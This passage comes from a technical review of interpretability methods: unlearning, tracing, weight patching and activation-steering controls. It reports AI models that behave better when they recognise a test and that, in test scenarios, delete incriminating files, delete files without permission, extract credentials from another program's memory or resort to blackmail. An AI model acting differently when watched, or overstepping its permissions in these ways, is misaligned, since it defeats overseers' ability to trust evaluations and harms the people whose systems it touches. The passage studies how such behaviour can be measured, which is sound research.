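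*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted data on a larger scale. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods of *unlearning*, which try to remove chosen information from a trained model, to three of the groups.

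The best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as a method that was given the location of the weights storing them. But SimNPO's changes barely distinguished those weights from others, with an AUC of 0.515 (chance is 0.5) against 0.915 for the informed method. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the erased ones again. Email addresses resurfaced least often with the informed method, but SimNPO was equally effective for phone and driver's licence numbers.

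An unlearning method can thus succeed on the usual tests while missing the weights where the data was stored. It is less certain how much knowing the location helps, because the method that was given the location also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Real models are also unlikely to confine a person's details to a fixed set of weights.

### Source sites and transit sites

Tracing can give a high score to a component that only passes information on. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why edits guided by tracing are fragile. In their account, MLP blocks in earlier layers look up facts about a subject, and later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Changing the extraction step leaves the fact in the model, so a different question may still retrieve it.

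They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by changing which sport the models associate with particular athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the result with that of fine-tuning the same number of parameters in locations chosen by tracing.

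| Test after editing | Lookup layers | Places chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on half of the erased facts, then test the other half | About 20% of the lost accuracy returns | Up to 63% returns |
| Read the original sport from early layers with a probe | Least readable of all the locations tested | Almost fully readable |

Edits at the lookup layers also carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than other edits did. The probe result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The retraining and multiple-choice tests don't have that problem, but retraining showed a difference between the locations on only one task. On the other tasks, the models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit was.

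Guo and colleagues present this as a partial answer to Hase and colleagues, which is fair. Both studies find that tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether the model gives the new answer, which edits in many places can achieve. The edit's location matters more for whether the old answer stays gone under new questions and further training, so this is a better test of a location claim.

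Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separate the two kinds of site more directly. They compare a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions, and run both on the same input. Copying a head's *activation* from the trained model also copies everything that earlier components contributed to it. Copying only the head's *weights* into the base model transfers just what training changed in that head. The score for component c is

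E(c) = [F(base with c's new weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)],

where F is how closely an internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction.

Suppose F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained one. Copying a head's activation raises F to 0.5, closing half of the gap, but copying its weights raises F only to 0.23, closing 5% of it. The head probably passes on a signal that starts elsewhere. Sun and colleagues find likely sources in the early layers, heads that gather and route the signal in the middle layers, and components that turn it into a response in later layers. They also used the scores to decide how to merge specialised models, and this method had the best average performance of those they compared.

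A low weight score doesn't rule out a source, though. New weights may do nothing in the base model if they depend on signals that only the trained model produces, just as denoising only one input of an AND gate has no effect. For attention heads, the researchers copied only the weights that form queries and outputs, so they would miss changes in how a head reads the tokens it attends to.

### Choosing where to steer

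Steering requires a place where a small change has a large effect, and a component that passes information along may work as well as the one that produces it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, chose attention heads by how strongly they mediate the difference between two long responses, such as one in verse and one in prose. In tests on refusal, sycophancy and changes of style in three models, steering only a few heads worked better with heads chosen by mediation than with heads chosen using probes.

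This is good evidence that interventions are a better guide to steering than correlations. It is weaker evidence that the chosen heads normally determine whether the model refuses or flatters. Wang and Veitch's heads also looked special until trained edits worked elsewhere. Testing trained edits at random heads on these three behaviours would show how much of the advantage comes from the heads themselves.

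## Steering tests in frontier models and their controls

AI companies also steer models to find out why they behave as they do. For example, if a model behaves well in a safety test, its developer may want to know whether that is partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Activation patching would need two prompts that differ only in whether the model takes the situation to be real, and such pairs are hard to write for a long scenario full of emails, files and tools. With steering, the researcher instead finds a direction that seems to represent "this is a test", pushes the model's activations away from it, and checks whether the behaviour gets worse.

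If a model behaves worse when researchers steer its activations to suppress its recognition of a test, that recognition may have been keeping it well behaved. But a large enough push in many other directions might have had the same effect, so the strength of the evidence depends on the controls, the other directions that researchers push along for comparison.

### Subtracting a direction and erasing it

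Steering usually adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the state, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. A negative α is said to suppress or inhibit the direction. Another option is to erase the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Suppose a state's coordinate along v is 3 at one token and 0 at another. Steering with α = −5 changes the coordinates to −2 and −5, whereas erasing the direction sets both to 0. Steering changes even the token where the representation was absent, and it can push the model into states that no ordinary input produces. A change in behaviour after subtraction therefore doesn't show that the model would have behaved the same way if the representation had been inactive.

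### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, describes a steering test of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80% of the time, the model wrote that it was being tested, and it never took a misaligned action.

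The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support this recognition:

| Source of the direction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features that became more active on misalignment tests during training | 4 | "Fake or suspicious content" |
| Other sparse autoencoder features | 6 | "Living in a simulation or dream" |
| The difference in activations between two contrasting prompts | 4 | A "fictional scenario" against a "real scenario" |

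They suppressed one direction at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without seriously degrading the output, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. As a control, they repeated the experiment with ten random sparse autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features.

| Condition | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions |
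|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Over 80% | 0% |
| Chosen directions suppressed | Significantly fewer for all 14 | Mostly 0% or 1–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Random features | Smaller reductions | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (an earlier model), no steering | Not part of the comparison | About 11% |

The effect depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, suppression produced one or a few misaligned actions, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In financial crime tests, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing some directions increased concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

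Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the model uses these features when nobody intervenes. They used 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model because the final version almost always mentioned the test. Among the responses that did not mention it, the features' activity predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. This supports a small role for the features in normal runs, but the role could be larger, because a feature that is active in nearly every scenario can't explain much of the difference between responses.

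### What ten random features can rule out

The results for random features are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that steering any feature this strongly makes the model misbehave. But with only ten random features, even if none has an effect, up to 26% of all such features could still have one, at 95% confidence. The 8–9% figure is also the largest of 14 results, so it is more likely to be high by chance.

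The control also doesn't match the four directions built from pairs of prompts. Anthropic scaled these by a common factor without making their lengths equal, so a random feature with the length of a sparse autoencoder direction is a poor baseline for them. One of the four produced the card's most striking example, in which the model deleted incriminating files it would normally have left alone. It did so without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for misaligned actions in unsteered runs. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

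A direction could also combine recognition of a test with something that affects ethical behaviour directly. Anthropic considers this less likely because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

A drop in how often a model mentions being tested also does not show that it has stopped recognising tests. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering at the same strength while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The models' self-reports and behaviour responded to largely separate directions. Suppressing a direction could similarly affect whether a model mentions a test more than whether it acts on recognising one. In some models, mentions cannot serve as a check because they are too rare. *Toward Dealing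 with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested.

### Emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used steering to study why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive action, then steered the model as it continued from there.

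They tested many directions, including *emotion vectors*, which come from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions, and *persona vectors*, which come from prompting a model to adopt different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Direction added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
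| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

The card reports the difference between adding each vector and subtracting it, which controls for any effect that both directions share. Suppose the model acts destructively 15% of the time without steering, 30% when researchers add a vector and 20% when they subtract it. Both interventions raise the rate, perhaps because both disturb the model, but the reported difference is only 10 points.

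The same pattern appeared in unsteered transcripts. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless choices, while negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active. This is better evidence that the model normally uses these vectors than the weak predictions in the Sonnet 4.5 study. The researchers had picked the three groups of vectors from a large set, and this result makes it less likely that the groups' effects were due to chance.

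The emotion vectors' contribution is less clear. The researchers found that reasoning before acting generally makes destructive actions less likely, and the vectors change how much the model reasons. Any direction that shortened the reasoning by the same amount might have the same effect, even if it were unrelated to emotion. Comparing the emotion vectors with such a direction would test this.

### When a stronger push reverses the effect

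In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to complete a task, so it began searching for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the session. If this feature promoted the search, adding it should have made the search more likely.

Instead, both adding and subtracting it made the search less likely. After subtraction, the model did not consider searching and continued with ordinary methods. After a large enough addition, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In other scenarios, moderate additions made the misaligned action more likely and larger ones made it less likely. This reversal occurred at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain it.

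Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so that weak steering makes the action more salient and stronger steering triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature support this, as all were negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But they are less persuasive evidence than the refusals, because their cosine similarity to the feature was at most 0.13, so each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

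A test at one strength could therefore support opposite conclusions about the same feature, depending on the strength chosen. Comparing the search rates after adding and subtracting the feature would also mislead. If both changes lowered the rate from 80% to 10%, the difference between them would be zero, even though the feature affects the behaviour. Measuring the search rate across the whole range of strengths reveals the reversal, and reading the responses shows that the two falls have different causes.

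### Unrelated sentences change blackmail rates

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. They followed the version in the later Claude Opus 4.6 system card and used a scenario in which an AI agent can resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, describes the results but gives no blackmail rates.

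The researchers steered along the difference between prompts about evaluation and prompts about real use. As controls, they used differences between sentences unrelated to testing or ethics, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top". According to Smith, this control changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation vector did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and often said it was in an evaluation.

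This undermines attempts to infer a vector's effect from its label. If changing the shelf affects behaviour as much as changing whether the situation is a test, the change in behaviour is not evidence that the vector's evaluation content was responsible. It also weakens Anthropic's argument that its prompts are unlikely to affect ethical behaviour directly because they don't mention it, since the sentences about a book don't mention it either.

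But the result doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant. Steering towards "top shelf" made GLM-5 mention evaluations more often, so the book vector may have changed the model's evaluation awareness. If so, subtracting the control's effect from the evaluation vector's effect would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. Alternatively, both vectors may have changed something more general, such as how carefully the model reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers could steer along the book direction while holding the state's coordinate along the evaluation direction at its normal value. If the blackmail rate still changed, the book vector would be acting at least partly through something other than the evaluation direction.

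The GLM-5 result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding of no misaligned actions with random features, because the two tests used different models and controls. Anthropic's random features did not match its four prompt-based directions, for which differences between sentences are the natural comparison. The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results.

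Other directions can have large effects in similar scenarios. *TrustMI* (2026) steered models along a direction for how much an assistant trusts its user. In a murder scenario, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model took harmful actions 76% of the time without steering, and from 4% to 100% of the time with it, depending on the strength. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five supposedly different behavioural traits and concluded that they all moved the model along one axis, how far it acts on its own initiative. Researchers who had tested only one of the five vectors could easily have taken its effect as evidence that it controlled that trait.

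### What a control has to match

A control direction should resemble the tested direction in every respect that could change the behaviour, apart from the variable in question.

| What to match | What could go wrong otherwise | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The tested vector has more effect only because it is longer | Equalise the lengths and measure how far each edit moves the state |
| Fluency and reasoning | The model misbehaves because it reasons badly | Compare coherence, ability and the amount of reasoning |
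| Naturalness | The control points where real activations hardly vary, so later layers may ignore it | Draw it from the natural spread of activations, or build it from real text |
| Construction | The method itself introduces an effect | Build both vectors by the same procedure |

A control vector's strength matters even when the vector points mostly in an irrelevant direction. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction u. A push of strength α along v moves the state by α cos θ along u, where θ is the angle between v and u. A control with a cosine of 0.1 and a strength of 10 therefore moves the state by 1 along u, the same distance as a tested vector with a cosine of 0.5 and a strength of 2.

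Removing garbled transcripts is only a partial check, because a model can write fluently while reasoning less carefully. According to Smith, the GLM-5 study also measured performance on mathematics and on BFCL, a test of tool use. These tests can reveal a general loss of ability, but they might miss a model that thinks less about the consequences of its actions.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared steering vectors derived from insecure computer code, which make a model misbehave beyond coding, with control vectors built in much the same way from secure code. In Qwen3.5-27B, the insecure-code vectors produced misalignment scores of 23% and 35% on two sets of harmful requests, while the secure-code vectors produced no harmful responses. Nearly all the secure-code responses were coherent, so garbled output doesn't explain the lack of harmful ones. However, the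 vectors were not scaled to the same length, so the same strength setting may have changed the model's activations by different amounts.

Random noise is a weaker control. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. In a reader's replication, steering towards the automated grader raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random Gaussian vector raised it only to 24. The reader also tested two parts of the contrast separately, and the score was 42 with a vector for the evaluator alone and 13 with one for the grading criterion alone. Comparing these two vectors is a better test of which variable matters than the Gaussian control, because both come from meaningful differences between prompts.

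### Scrambling the labels

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, developed a stricter control while studying whether models' explanations draw on what caused their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation uses the cue anyway.

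Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that captured which option the cue named, and erased them from the state at the end of the answer prompt. The effect was how far this moved the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, as a fraction of the movement from changing the cue itself. Two controls went through the same intervention:

- a random direction drawn to match the natural spread of activations at that site;
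- a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling which option each cue named.

The random direction tests whether a typical direction would have the same effect. The scrambled one tests whether the fitting procedure would, without correct information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh compares the two effects with a ratio:

R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the tested direction|.

If the tested direction has an effect of 0.10 and the scrambled one 0.07, R is 0.7, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the cue's identity. The tested direction passes only if the upper end of R's 95% confidence interval is below 0.5, its own effect is clearly different from zero, and the control's effect is small. Eftekharizadeh set these thresholds before looking at the test data, and chose the layer by how well it encoded the cue rather than by where the intervention worked.

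In Llama-3.2-3B, where the effect was largest, the result passed the random control but failed the scrambled one. The fitted directions explained about 95% of the variation between cues in new examples, and in all three repetitions, erasing them had a larger effect than erasing random directions. But the scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size.

One other model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits along the tested and control directions differed in size. The experiment also changed two things at once: which option the cue named and whether the cue agreed with the answer being explained. The pass therefore doesn't isolate the effect of which option the cue named. Failing the test means only that the experiment didn't show that the model uses the cue, since the model might still use it by a route the intervention missed.

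Scrambling the labels would also suit evaluation awareness, but it needs many pairs of prompts. A researcher with hundreds of pairs could swap the labels "test" and "real" in a random half, average the differences again and rescale the result to the original length. Swapping the labels of a single pair only reverses the vector's sign, so scrambling can't provide a control for Anthropic's four prompt-based directions for Sonnet 4.5, each of which came from one pair. An unrelated pair, such as the sentences about a book, is a reasonable substitute.

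### A model trained to behave differently when tested

Even a specific effect does not show that the steered model behaves as it would in real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested this with a model trained to add type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The researchers therefore knew how the model should behave in each setting. A steering vector suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as if deployed even during evaluations.

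This shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour in at least one case where researchers know the right answer. But type hints are a fairly easy target, because they are optional and a model might also leave them out if steering merely disrupted it. A harder test would use a model that *adds* something in deployment, and check that unrelated vectors of the same size don't produce the same addition.
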